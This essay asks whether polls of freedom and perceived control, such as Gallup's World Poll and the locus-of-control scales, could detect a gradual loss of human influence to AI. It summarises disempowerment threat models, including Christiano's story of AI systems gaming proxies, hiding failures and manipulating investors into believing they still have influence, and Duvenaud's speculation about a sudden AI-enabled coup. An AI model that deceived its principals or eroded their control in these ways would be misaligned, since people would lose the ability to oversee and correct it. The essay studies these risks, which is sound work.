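# Can surveys of perceived freedom and control detect a loss of human influence?

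## The gradual-loss story and what it predicts people will feel

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed form of AI risk in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to depend on people. Most older accounts of catastrophic AI risk describe a powerful system that surprises its makers and suddenly seizes control. The gradual version requires no seizure, and people may stay prosperous for a long time while their influence shrinks. Polling organisations already ask people in many countries how satisfied they are with their freedom and how much control they feel they have over their lives. Would people's answers change if they were gradually losing influence?

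Suppose a nurse picks her shifts each month from a list that scheduling software draws up. Neither she nor her ward manager can change how the software builds the list, but it usually includes hours she likes. If a pollster asks whether she is satisfied with her freedom to choose, she says yes. If the pollster asks whether her own actions affect what happens to her at work, she says yes again, since she works exactly the hours she picked. Then she and the rest of the ward decide they want the same colleagues together on every night shift, which the list has never offered. The manager sympathises, but the next month's list is no different.

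### Satisfaction, perceived control and influence

The pollster asks about satisfaction with freedom, which is whether the nurse likes the choices open to her, and perceived control, which is her belief that her own actions affect what happens to her. Accounts of gradual disempowerment are about human influence, which is how far outcomes would change if people wanted something different. The nurse had no influence over the list even in the months when it suited her, but she had no occasion to find that out then. The manager signs the roster and so has a formal right over it, but he lacks decision authority, the effective power to settle the matter.

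The same distinction holds for whole societies, although it is harder to pin down there. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. No single person or body exercises that capacity; it arises from culture, markets and many institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses an illustrative scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective human influence), and acknowledges that any score involves a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single score also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

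Delegation alone does not count as a loss on this definition. People routinely hand decisions to others while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the people in charge. A society that had delegated wisely to AI would probably be satisfied, so satisfaction in a survey fits a good outcome as well as a bad one. The difference is whether people could still alter the arrangement if they changed their minds.

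How well a survey question can detect a loss of human influence depends on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that the measure falls when influence falls, and specificity is the chance that it does not fall when influence has not fallen. Either figure can mislead when quoted alone. Suppose that answers to a question would drop in one in ten countries where people were losing influence, and also in one in ten countries where they were not. The question's specificity would be 90 percent, which sounds good, but it would be useless as a warning because a drop would be equally likely whether or not people were losing influence.

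### Christiano's easily measured goals

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), set out an early version of the gradual story in *What failure looks like* (2019). He gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on a very large scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure and progress on goals that are not.

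Christiano gives several such pairs. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime. Two of his pairs bear directly on surveys of freedom and control. He contrasts improving a person's reported life satisfaction with actually helping them live a good life, and increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their effective control over resources. So he expected from the start that reported satisfaction would drift away from how good people's lives actually are, and the drift should be faster once an organisation uses the survey answers to guide its decisions.

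In Christiano's story, institutions adopt proxies for what people care about, and AI systems pursue those proxies ever more effectively. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation appears to address real problems, but increasingly does so by undermining people's ability to perceive them. For a while, people recognise what is going wrong, improve the proxies and restrict the worst manipulation. Then making these corrections becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and that work also passes to systems that optimise something measurable. He calls this ending "going out with a whimper" and contrasts it with a scenario in which influence-seeking AI systems cause a sudden breakdown.

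The investors in his story own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to affect the world. Eventually they have no real impact, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they do. Such an investor would report high satisfaction and high perceived control while having almost no influence. The nurse would discover her situation when she wanted something new, but the investor would not, since his advisers could report success on the new request as easily as on the old one.

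Christiano argues from incentives without data, and commenters at the time complained that the post had too little concrete detail. The argument also assumes that AI systems will pursue proxies at people's expense. If developers could build systems that reliably served what people want on reflection, the investors would have honest advisers and most of the story would no longer hold.

### Institutions that no longer need people

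Jan Kulveit and co-authors removed much of that dependence on badly behaved AI in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because the problem is how whole institutions behave once they no longer need people.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people control them explicitly, such as through voting and consumer choice, and because these systems have needed human participation to function, which gives them a reason to look after the participants. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, but one funded by taxes on AI profits has little such incentive to ensure that they have representation. As AI becomes the more competitive choice for labour,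 decision-making, art and even companionship, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and competitors who give in displace those who resist.

The authors also argue that the losses reinforce one another. Citizens might try to use state power to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the same process as local delegations that accumulate, many of them rational when made. So there is no single decision to object to, and no obvious date when a pollster should expect a reaction.

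David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, put the argument about states more bluntly in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects human politicians to become something like a conduit for advice from AI systems. He thinks this would make parties and representation work better in the short run, and that people would feel better served by politicians than before. If he is right, survey ratings of political representation could rise in the early stages of a decline in human influence.

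The strongest published doubts are about who would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own capital, that AI systems could invest it for them, and that governments could tax what the AI systems earned. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed. He therefore finds it far more plausible that power would concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials than that everyone would lose it. He guesses that a loss of power by all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, adds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

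Davidson's objection matters less for surveys than for the overall risk, because most people still lose influence in his preferred scenario, and they would be almost all of the respondents in a survey of the general public. The objection does matter for how they would feel, since people who watch a few others gain power can compare themselves with those few.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

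Economic losses of influence come in two forms that would feel very different. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. The relative form can coexist with rising living standards. For example, an economy might produce 100 units, of which 90 go to people and 10 to purposes that no person chose. If it later produces 10,000 units and people receive 900, they are ten times richer, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 9 percent.

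Nothing in ordinary life would show people that their share had shrunk. A woman who compares her circumstances with those of ten years ago sees an improvement. If she compares herself with her neighbours, she may see no change, because their share has shrunk along with hers. People have together lost the ability to direct what the economy does, but few used it in a way they would miss from one year to the next. The prosperity is real, so a survey that records satisfaction with it is accurate, but that satisfaction reflects the absolute amount people have, not their share.

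Duvenaud describes the passage from one form to the other in stages. In the short run most goods and services become much cheaper, which "looks really good for the average human". People may then live in comfort for a long period, having lost most of their influence, while the machine economy keeps growing. The frightening phase comes when some basic resource such as land or power becomes scarce again and people have to compete for it with machines. He draws a comparison with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly failed to share in the wealth that industry created. As far as he understands the history, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

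Duvenaud calls the later part of this sequence one of the fuzzier parts of the argument, and he does not rule out that humans will go on collecting a small rent forever. In that case humans would be permanently disempowered in relative terms but never in absolute terms, and reported satisfaction might stay high indefinitely.

### Three versions of what people would feel

The case for gradual disempowerment does not clearly predict that people will be content or that their survey answers will hold steady. Christiano writes that much of the population would already have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily", but the reasons they give mostly concern the difficulty of resisting. They also say that AI would give states new influence over culture and behaviour,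 so people could miss what is happening. They do not predict that people will be satisfied, and they propose indicators of who takes decisions. The literature contains at least three different expectations about how people will feel, and each implies something different for surveys.

In one version of the gradual-loss story, people do not notice the loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which elections continue while representatives ratify the recommendations of algorithms, and societies lose the capacity to perceive the erosion of their values as it happens. Davidson gives a more detailed mechanism in trying to build the strongest case for a view he doubts. He suggests that people come to prefer AI systems that play down the loss, partly because a flattering account justifies what they are already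 doing. In his account, they also dismiss rigorous studies showing that their systems reason badly about the future, because they take the warnings as attacks on their status. Under these conditions, every survey question about freedom or control would have a sensitivity close to zero, and some answers might improve. A minority would still use truthful systems, but their answers would barely change a national average.

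In a second version, people are uneasy but can't say why. Christiano expects this of the broader population, along with poorly directed populist pushes for reform. He expects educated elites to be unsure whether things are going well, since people really would be getting richer for a while. Duvenaud predicts a sharper feeling among voters, who will be frustrated at each election because they "won't be able to vote for their policy preferences". Politicians will promise to keep humans in charge and protect jobs, but competition will leave them unable to deliver.

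Unease of this sort might well show up in surveys, though perhaps not in answers about personal freedom. A person can be satisfied with the choices in her own life and still be convinced that the country is heading somewhere bad. Questions about politics and the direction of society would be more likely to detect her discontent, but they would not show what caused it. Christiano says that in the short term the forces taking control away from humans look much like corporate lobbying, or like the ordinary trouble of getting officials to act for the people they represent. Citizens complained about both long before AI. More negative answers could therefore reflect gradual disempowerment or a run of bad governments, and the respondents themselves could not say which.

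The remaining version concerns a late stage, when the loss becomes obvious. Christiano imagines leaders discovering that they do not control the institutions they nominally lead. A military commander, for example, finds that an order is ignored. The leaders may panic and respond strongly, but they would have to act through the same institutions. For the wider public, the equivalent would be absolute disempowerment, in which people could not afford land, energy or food. Scores on almost any survey question about freedom or control would fall at that point, so the surveys would be very sensitive to the loss.

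In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. A survey question is therefore useful as a warning only if its scores fall while people can still restore their influence. Its sensitivity should be judged by the chance of a drop before that point, because a single overall figure can hide the difference between early and late warnings.

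Proponents and critics disagree about how much time there would be. Davidson finds the slow pace somewhat reassuring, because people would understand the problem much better as it began to play out and could use powerful AI to respond. Duvenaud replies, in effect, that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, citing the approach of the First World War. He also thinks the most likely course is that people's connection to the state and the military weakens slowly, and then something happens fast, such as a coup that few human soldiers are left to refuse. In that case, the public could go from mild unease to alarm between one annual survey and the next.

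## The freedom question in the Gallup World Poll

For two decades, Gallup, an American polling company, has asked the same question about freedom in its World Poll, a yearly survey of people aged 15 and over in about 140 countries. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) gives the exact wording. The interviewer begins "In (this country), are you satisfied or dissatisfied with" and then reads out three items, the last of which is "Your freedom to choose what you do with your life". The interviewer records each answer as satisfied or dissatisfied, with separate codes for people who don't know or refuse to answer.

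The other two items are efforts to deal with the poor and to preserve the environment. Questions about confidence in the military, the courts and the national government come next in the codebook's list. People therefore hear the freedom question among questions about how well the country works, and some may treat it as a judgment of the government. The wording concerns only the respondent's own life. It covers satisfaction with freedom but not perceived control, so the nurse whose software draws up her shifts could truthfully answer "satisfied" in every month when those shifts suited her.

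Gallup uses two-way answers for most of its questions to reduce the effect of cultural habits, such as the tendency in some countries to avoid the ends of a long scale. These answers don't record degrees of satisfaction. Someone who goes from delighted with her freedom to barely content with it still says "satisfied", so the country's figure changes only when people switch from one answer to the other.

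### From one answer to a country percentage

Suppose an interviewer visits the nurse's home. Gallup has chosen between 100 and 125 small areas of the country, and in each one the interviewer follows a fixed route from a starting address and tries every third household. A computer then picks one person aged 15 or over from the household at random. The nurse lives with two other adults, so she had a one in three chance of being picked, while someone living alone would have been certain to be picked. Gallup therefore gives her answer three times the weight of an answer from someone living alone.

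Gallup also corrects for unequal chances of selection among areas and households. It then compares the sample with census figures for gender, age and, where good data exist, education or socioeconomic status, and raises the weight of any group with too few respondents. The country's percentage is the total weight of satisfied respondents divided by the total weight of all respondents. For example, a sample might consist of the nurse, who is satisfied and has a weight of 3, a satisfied man who shares his home with one other adult (weight 2), and a dissatisfied woman who lives alone (weight 1). The result would be 5/6, or 83 percent, although only two of the three are satisfied.

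Real samples usually have about 1,000 people, so chance still affects the result. For Singapore in 2023, Gallup gives a maximum margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, which applies to percentages near 50. For a percentage near 82, the margin would be about 3.4 points. A comparison between two years contains the error of both surveys, so the difference has to reach roughly five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If satisfaction fell by one point a year, as it might during a gradual loss of influence, a clear decline would take about five years to appear.

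Changes in how Gallup interviews people can also affect the figures. Gallup switched to telephone interviews everywhere in 2020 because of COVID-19 and returned to face-to-face interviews in 51 countries in 2021. In 2023 it added web questionnaires in 26 countries where it normally interviews by telephone, and it surveyed China entirely over the web. Some people answer more frankly on a screen than to an interviewer, so a small change in the figures in those years may have come from the change in method.

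### What the World Happiness Report does with the answers

The freedom question is best known for its use in the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries each year by how people rate their own lives. The ranking comes from a different World Poll question, in which people place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. The report's researchers use the freedom question afterwards to explain why countries' average ladder scores differ, so it has no effect on the ranking.

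The World Happiness Report uses an equation to predict a country's average ladder score from six variables: income per person (on a logarithmic scale), healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, generosity, freedom from corruption and freedom to make life choices. Together they account for more than three-quarters of the variation in scores between countries and years. Each variable has a coefficient, the amount by which the predicted score rises when the variable rises by one unit. Freedom's contribution to a country's score is the country's figure for freedom minus the lowest national figure, multiplied by the coefficient. For example, if the coefficient were 1.2 and the lowest country had 30 percent satisfied with their freedom, a country with 82 percent satisfied would get 1.2 × (0.82 − 0.30), or about 0.6 of a point on the ladder.

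A variable that helps to predict happiness in this way carries some information, but not necessarily about influence. If everyone in a country were like the deceived investors in Christiano's story, satisfied with their freedom and their lives but without any influence, the country would still fit the equation very well.

The equation doesn't separate causes from effects either. The researchers describe the six factors as correlations, not clean causal estimates, partly because some of the data come from the same survey, and they note that happiness can affect some of the factors. A cheerful person may be more satisfied with everything, including her freedom. In 2018 they tested the effect of using the same respondents twice by randomly dividing them into two groups and using one group's answers to explain the other's ladder scores. The effects shrank by only 2 to 3 percent, so individual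 mood doesn't produce most of the link. But the test can't remove anything that both groups share, such as a growing economy, a national habit of giving positive answers or a government that people are afraid to criticise.

To validate the question as a measure of influence, researchers would need to compare the answers with an independent record of how much outcomes in each country depend on what people want. No such record exists for 140 countries. Gallup compares the answers with ratings of political rights and civil liberties, which are at best a partial substitute, because people can have excellent rights on paper and in practice and still have little effect on their country's economy.

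### Two decades of rising satisfaction

Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reviews the answers since 2006, when 71 percent of adults in the median country were satisfied with their freedom. The figure fell to 65 percent in 2008, at the onset of the global financial crisis, and reached a record 82 percent in 2025, when 17 percent were dissatisfied. However, the median satisfaction rate has stayed near 80 percent since 2017.

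Gallup's worldwide figure of 82 percent is the median of 138 countries, not the share of the world's people who are satisfied, so a country of one million people counts as much as India. Countries below the median can also fall much further without changing it. The United States is already below it, and American satisfaction could drop to 30 percent while the median stayed at 82. A loss of influence that began in the few countries with the most advanced AI would not show up in this figure.

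Gallup surveyed 108 countries in both 2006 and 2025. Satisfaction with freedom rose by at least ten points in 54 of them and fell by at least ten points in eight. The largest gains were in the Balkans, the Caucasus, and Eastern and Central Europe. Across 29 countries in these regions, most of them once under communist rule, the median share of people satisfied rose from 49 percent in 2009 to 69 percent in 2017 and 82 percent in 2025. Kosovo gained 54 points, Albania 42, and Bosnia and Herzegovina 39.

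Greece had the steepest fall, 22 points, followed by Lebanon with 18. Satisfaction also fell by 16 points in the United States, 15 in France, 13 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Canada. These four countries averaged near 90 percent in 2006, among the highest figures in the world. Now only about three in four people in the United States, France and the United Kingdom are satisfied.

### Gallup's figures against Freedom House's

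Freedom House, an organisation in Washington, has assessed political rights and civil liberties for more than half a century, and its ratings show the opposite trend. It scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with scores down in 54 countries and up in 35. The press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), puts the share of the world's people living in Free countries at 21 percent, down from 46 percent two decades ago. India, which Freedom House downgraded to Partly Free in 2020, accounts for much of that drop.

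Gallup finds only a loose association between its results and Freedom House's scores. The Nordic countries score high on both, but some other countries score very high on one and low on the other. The table compares Gallup's latest percentages with the scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| Country | Satisfied with their freedom (Gallup) | Score out of 100 (Freedom House) |
|---|---|---|
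| Cambodia | over 90% | 22 |
| Vietnam | over 90% | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | over 90% | 18 |
| Bahrain | over 90% | 12 |
| Greece | 48% | 85 |
| United States | about 75% | 81 |
| France | about 75% | 89 |
| United Kingdom | about 75% | 92 |

Changes in the two measures over time are just as hard to reconcile. Bahrain has lost 24 points on Freedom House's scale since 2005, yet more than nine in ten people there say they are satisfied. Satisfaction in Georgia has risen 34 percentage points since 2006, one of the seven largest gains, but Freedom House took four points off the country's score in 2025 alone, after police used disproportionate force against protesters and the authorities placed new legal restrictions on the opposition. Both measures fell in the United States. In Canada, satisfaction fell by ten percentage points, though Freedom House still gives the country 97 points out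 of 100.

Gallup suggests that part of the gap arises because its question is about personal, day-to-day freedom, while Freedom House assesses political rights and institutions. A shopkeeper in Vietnam cannot vote the Communist Party out, but she may be able to choose her trade, home and husband, and may have those choices in mind when she answers. This explanation is plausible for the Asian and Gulf countries. It would also limit what the question can reveal about gradual disempowerment. Accounts of that risk concern people's joint ability to steer the economy and the state, which could shrink even as their daily choices increased.

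Some respondents may be afraid to answer frankly. Gallup warns in its codebook that people under authoritarian governments may hold back, which can inflate scores. Asking the question alongside others about the country's performance could add to the pressure. Fear could account for some of the satisfaction in Bahrain or Cambodia, but not for the result in Greece or the declines in the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Afghan women gave Gallup extremely negative answers under the Taliban, so repression doesn't always produce favourable ones.

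Household finances fit more of the pattern. Gallup finds a strong positive association between satisfaction with freedom and how people feel about their household's finances, and countries with high satisfaction usually have few adults who find it difficult to live on their incomes. The worldwide low coincided with the financial crisis, and the two countries with the steepest falls, Greece and Lebanon, both went through severe economic crises. An association across countries doesn't prove that money drives the answers, but it is a plausible influence, because people who can't afford to move house or leave a bad job have fewer choices even when the law allows them to do both.

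A question whose answers follow household finances is poorly suited to detecting relative disempowerment, because reported satisfaction would rise as households got richer even while people's share of influence shrank. Satisfaction would fall once the loss became absolute, but by then it would be clear without a survey that something had gone wrong.

Some of the fall in Greek satisfaction may reflect a real loss of influence that Freedom House's score of 85 does not capture. In July 2015, Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout in a referendum, and about a week later their government accepted terms at least as strict. People who saw this had good reason to think that a free vote had not changed the outcome. But the same crisis brought mass unemployment, which would also have made people dissatisfied with the choices they had, and an answer of "satisfied" or "dissatisfied"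 cannot separate the two causes.

The remaining explanation, that people compare their freedom with a worse past, fits the dates in Eastern Europe poorly. Gallup notes that many of the biggest gains came in countries with memories of restrictions, and the biggest declines in countries where people had long taken freedom for granted. But in 2009, just twenty years after the fall of communism, when memories of it were fresher, the regional median was only 49 percent. If relief at the end of communism drove the answers, satisfaction should already have been high. Instead it rose later, closely following a rise in how people rated their lives in general, and growing prosperity explains that pattern better.

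Comparison may matter more in the established democracies, where about 90 percent of people were initially satisfied with their freedom and may judge small losses against that high standard. One explanation probably won't cover all of these countries. Women and people under 50 account for most of the recent decline in the United States, but Gallup did not find that pattern in France, the United Kingdom or Canada. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision ending the constitutional right to abortion might explain part of the American pattern, since it removed a choice from women of childbearing age, but Gallup's review does not test this.

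### Afghanistan after August 2021

If satisfaction with freedom hardly moved after a sudden loss that everyone knew about, there would be little reason to expect it to respond to a gradual one. On 15 August 2021 the Taliban captured Kabul and the elected government collapsed. In Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2022* (2022), Afghanistan's score dropped from 27 to 10. Political rights accounted for twelve of the seventeen points, as the Taliban replaced the elected president and parliament, abolished the election commissions and shut the opposition out of politics. They also reopened schools for boys but not for girls, dismissed women from jobs in government, education and the media, and restricted women's travel without a chaperone. These rules directly limit what women can choose to do with their lives, so answers to the freedom question should reflect them.

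Gallup found that 31 percent of Afghan women were satisfied with their freedom in 2019, before the Taliban takeover, compared with 66 percent a decade earlier. Men's satisfaction had also fallen as violence and political turmoil spread. *Afghans See Women Treated Worse After a Year Under Taliban* (Nusratty and Ray, 2022) reports that 29 percent of women were satisfied a year after the takeover. A sample of 1,000 people contains about 500 women, so a difference of two points between surveys could easily be due to chance. Among men and women together, 36 percent were satisfied, which matched the previous low.

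The large drop came the following year. *Freedom Fades, Suffering Remains for Women in Afghanistan* (Nusratty and Ray, 2023) reports that when Gallup's interviewers returned in July 2023, 11 percent of Afghan women were satisfied with their freedom. Gallup had never recorded a lower figure for any country or population. Satisfaction among men also reached its lowest point, though it remained higher than among women.

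Answers to other questions in the same poll changed much faster. Gallup classifies people as suffering if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years at 4 or lower on the ladder, and 94 percent of Afghans met that definition as the Taliban completed their takeover in 2021 (Gallup, 2022). The share who thought that women in their country were treated with respect also fell that year, to a record low of 31 percent (Nusratty and Ray, 2022, *Afghan Women and Men See Women Treated Worse After Taliban*), and then to 22 percent in 2022. Answers to the freedom question showed no clear effect until July 2023, nearly two years after the takeover.

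Nusratty and Ray think the fall probably came late because women had realised that the restrictions were permanent, as the Taliban had by then indicated that girls would stay out of school after the sixth grade. This is reasonable, but the Taliban also kept adding restrictions, such as a ban on women in parks and gyms in late 2022, so part of the fall may have been a response to these. The low starting figures also left less room for a decline in the first year, though the later drop of 18 points shows there was still some.

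The question therefore registered the loss strongly, but with a delay of nearly two years. The losses were severe and affected women's daily lives, and everyone knew who had caused them. People losing influence gradually to AI systems would have none of these clues. The delay would matter in the course that Duvenaud considers most likely, where a long, mild decline ends in something fast, such as a coup. Satisfaction can also fall for other reasons. Women's satisfaction fell by 35 points in the decade before 2019, more than it did after the takeover, so anyone who had only the survey figures would conclude that the greatest loss of freedom happened under the elected government.

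### Two other freedom questions

The World Values Survey, which academic researchers have run in waves since 1981, includes a question on control as well as choice. Interviewers explain that some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives, while others feel that what they do has no real effect on what happens to them. Respondents pick a number from 1, for no choice at all, to 10, for a great deal of choice.

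This question comes closer to measuring perceived control than Gallup's does. A person can be quite content and still report that her actions make little difference. The nurse would probably pick a high number while the lists suited her and a lower one after the ward's request came to nothing. Her answer to Gallup's question would change only if she minded enough to call herself dissatisfied. The ten-point scale also records smaller changes, such as a move from 8 to 6, even if she would still call herself satisfied.

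The question combines having attractive options with influencing which options exist, and a person could have one without the other. Someone with many attractive options and almost no influence over which options exist has no obvious number to pick. People would be in roughly that position if AI systems supplied a growing range of goods and services and also took over the decisions about what to supply. Low numbers are ambiguous too, because a religious person may pick one because she believes her life is in God's hands, without having lost influence over anything. Survey waves are usually about five years apart, so a sharp change could go unrecorded for a long time.

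The most recent of the three questions comes from *The Global Flourishing Study*, which covers more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and whose researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree that they have the freedom to pursue the things that are important to them, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported freedom* (2026). The answers there cover only 2023 and 2024, too short a period to compare with Gallup's twenty-year trend.

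Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see whose answers changed. Gallup interviews a new sample each time, so a steady national percentage could mean that nobody's feelings had changed, or that as many people had come to feel freer as less free. If the same people answered each time, a researcher could find those whose employers introduced an AI scheduling system between two surveys and compare their change with that of similar workers elsewhere. Dropout limits this method, because if people who felt powerless were more likely to stop answering, the average sense of freedom would rise even if nobody felt freer.

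The Flourishing Study's question is best suited to detecting a loss that blocks goals people already have, such as starting a business or studying. People whose ambitions shrink to fit their options, as later research on adaptation describes, could still strongly agree. The wording also leaves out goals that nobody can pursue alone. Questions about particular decisions come closer to covering such goals, but all three freedom questions concern the respondent's own life. In a country where no vote could change a law, someone who had never wanted one changed could give the most favourable answer to all three.

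## Locus-of-control and mastery scales

Psychologists were measuring beliefs about control four decades before Gallup began asking about freedom, usually with many statements instead of one question. Locus of control is whether a person attributes outcomes to their own actions (internal) or to luck, fate or powerful others (external). Julian Rotter published the best-known scale in *Generalized expectancies for internal versus external control of reinforcement* (1966). If AI systems took over decisions that people used to make, people might attribute more of what happens to them to outside forces, and their scores would become more external.

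### Rotter's pairs of statements

Rotter's scale has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents must choose one from each pair. The instructions tell them to pick the one they believe, even if they would like the other to be true. Six pairs are fillers, such as one about team sports, which make the purpose of the test less obvious. Each of the other 23 pairs sets an internal statement against an external one. The score is the number of external statements a person chooses, from 0 to 23. EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, reproduces the scale in full.

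Suppose the nurse whose software draws up her shifts answers three of the pairs. In the first, she can choose "What happens to me is my own doing" or a statement about sometimes lacking control over the direction of her life. She works the hours she picked, so she chooses the internal statement and scores 0. In the second, one statement says success comes from hard work and the other says people mostly land good jobs through lucky timing. She heard about her own job by chance, so she chooses the external statement and scores 1. In the third, one statement says the average citizen can influence government and the other says a few powerful people run the world. She chooses the powerful few and scores 1. Her total is 2 out of 3 under the University of Wisconsin's scoring key.

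Her total doesn't show that her two external answers have little to do with each other, since one is about luck in finding a job and the other is about political power. Five of the 23 scored pairs concern politics or world affairs, and the rest cover matters such as exam marks, friendship, leadership and personal plans. Two people could both score 5, one because she distrusts politicians and the other because he thinks luck decides what happens in his own life.

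Critics have also questioned whether people answer the pairs honestly. Kestenbaum and Hammersla argued in 1976 that the two statements in a pair should be equally respectable and that Rotter's often aren't (cited in Halpert and Hill, 2011, *28 Measures of Locus of Control*). In a culture that admires self-reliance, the internal statement may look better. If people came to admire self-reliance less, scores would become more external even if private beliefs stayed the same.

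### Chance, powerful others and mastery

In the early 1970s the psychologist Hanna Levenson objected that Rotter's scale grouped belief in luck with belief in control by powerful people. Someone who thinks that her boss and the government decide most things has people to blame or petition, unlike someone who thinks that luck does. Levenson wrote 24 statements and asked people how strongly they agreed with each. Eight attribute outcomes to the respondent, eight to chance and eight to powerful others. She matched many of them by topic. For example, separate statements attribute car accidents to the respondent's own driving, to luck and to the other driver.

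The distinction between powerful others and chance seems to matter for behaviour. Halpert and Hill report that Levenson found a difference in anti-pollution activism between people who scored high on powerful others and people who scored high on chance. Lindbloom and Faw, in *Three measures of locus of control*, gave 175 undergraduates Levenson's scale, Rotter's scale and a third general scale. The element common to Rotter's scale and the third scale was closely associated with Levenson's chance factor. The sample was one small group of students, but the result suggests that a rise in general external scores may mostly reflect a stronger belief in luck, so these scores may be a poor way to detect a transfer of authority.

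On Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler's 1978 mastery scale, people rate their agreement with seven statements. Examples include having little control over the things that happen to them and being able to do anything they set their mind to. The statements name almost no outside causes. The closest the scale comes to mentioning powerful others is a statement about being pushed around in life.

Cobb-Clark and Schurer (2011), in *Two Economists’ Musings on the Stability of Locus of Control*, use the mastery statements to measure locus of control. They add up the ratings, from 1 to 7, of the five statements that express a lack of control, subtract the ratings of the two that express control, and add 16. Scores run from 7 (completely internal) to 49 (completely external). The average answers in their Australian survey give a score of about 18.5, so most people feel largely in control, and the score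 could rise considerably if they came to feel less so.

Despite that label, the mastery scale comes closer to measuring perceived control, while Levenson's statements concern where control lies when the person does not have it. This gives the mastery scale an advantage in detecting the effects of AI. After the ward fails to get the night shifts it wants, the nurse can agree more strongly that she has little control without working out whether the manager, the hospital or the software is responsible.

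### One's own life and people in general

Some of Rotter's pairs are about the respondent's own life, and others are about people in general, students or the average citizen. A respondent's beliefs about the two can differ. A woman may be sure that she runs her own life but that ordinary citizens have no say in how the country is run. Someone else may believe that hard work generally pays off but that an employer's prejudice has held him back. Levenson avoided the problem by asking people only about their own experience.

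Her solution makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the statements closest to human influence in the sense meant here, which people hold collectively. The nurse's belief that she can make her own plans work is weak evidence about whether voters could change the rules on scheduling software if they wanted to. Rotter's pair of statements about the average citizen at least addresses collective influence.

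Respondents have less evidence for judging statements about people in general than statements about their own lives. A nurse knows from experience whether she gets the shifts she asks for, but her beliefs about citizens and governments come largely from news, conversation and the party she supports. Her answer about citizens could therefore change after a scandal or an election defeat that left people's influence unchanged. It could also stay the same while their influence fell, if nobody reported the fall.

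Researchers can keep both kinds of belief and score them separately. The psychologists David Reid and Edward Ware did this in 1974 with a scale that scores fatalism, self-control and control over the social system separately. One of its paired statements is that institutions in society have considerable control over the respondent. In 1983 Delroy Paulhus divided perceived control into personal achievement, personal relationships and the socio-political world. Carnegie Mellon University's *Spheres of Control Scale, Version I* describes a version, modified for one study, that kept the personal and interpersonal parts and dropped the socio-political one. That was probably sensible for the study, but the socio-political part, which overlaps with what political scientists call political efficacy, matters most for gradual disempowerment.

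### Which statements could register automated decisions

None of these scales mentions automated systems, so a respondent has to fit an AI system into a category written for something else. Levenson's powerful-others statements come closest, but they refer to powerful people, people in positions of power and strong pressure groups. The nurse would have to see the software, or the company behind it, as having power over her before she agreed with them. If she thinks of the software as a convenient tool, her answers will not change.

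Some of her answers could even move in the wrong direction. One of Levenson's statements is that getting what one wants requires pleasing the people above. When the manager drew up the roster, the nurse had to stay on good terms with him. Software now draws it up without favouritism, so she may disagree with the statement and appear less dominated by powerful others than before, although she has no more influence over the roster. The table applies the same reasoning to other statements, which are paraphrased.

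| Statement | Scale | Likely answer after software takes over a decision |
|---|---|---|
| I have to please the people above me | Levenson, powerful others | Less agreement, since there is no one to please |
| Powerful people determine most of what happens to me | Levenson, powerful others | More agreement only if the person sees the system or its owner as a power |
| When I get what I want, it is luck | Levenson, chance | More agreement if the decisions look arbitrary |
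| Most of us are victims of forces we can't understand or control | Rotter | More agreement if people are worried about AI in general |
| I have little control over what happens to me | Mastery | More agreement if the person wants something the system refuses |

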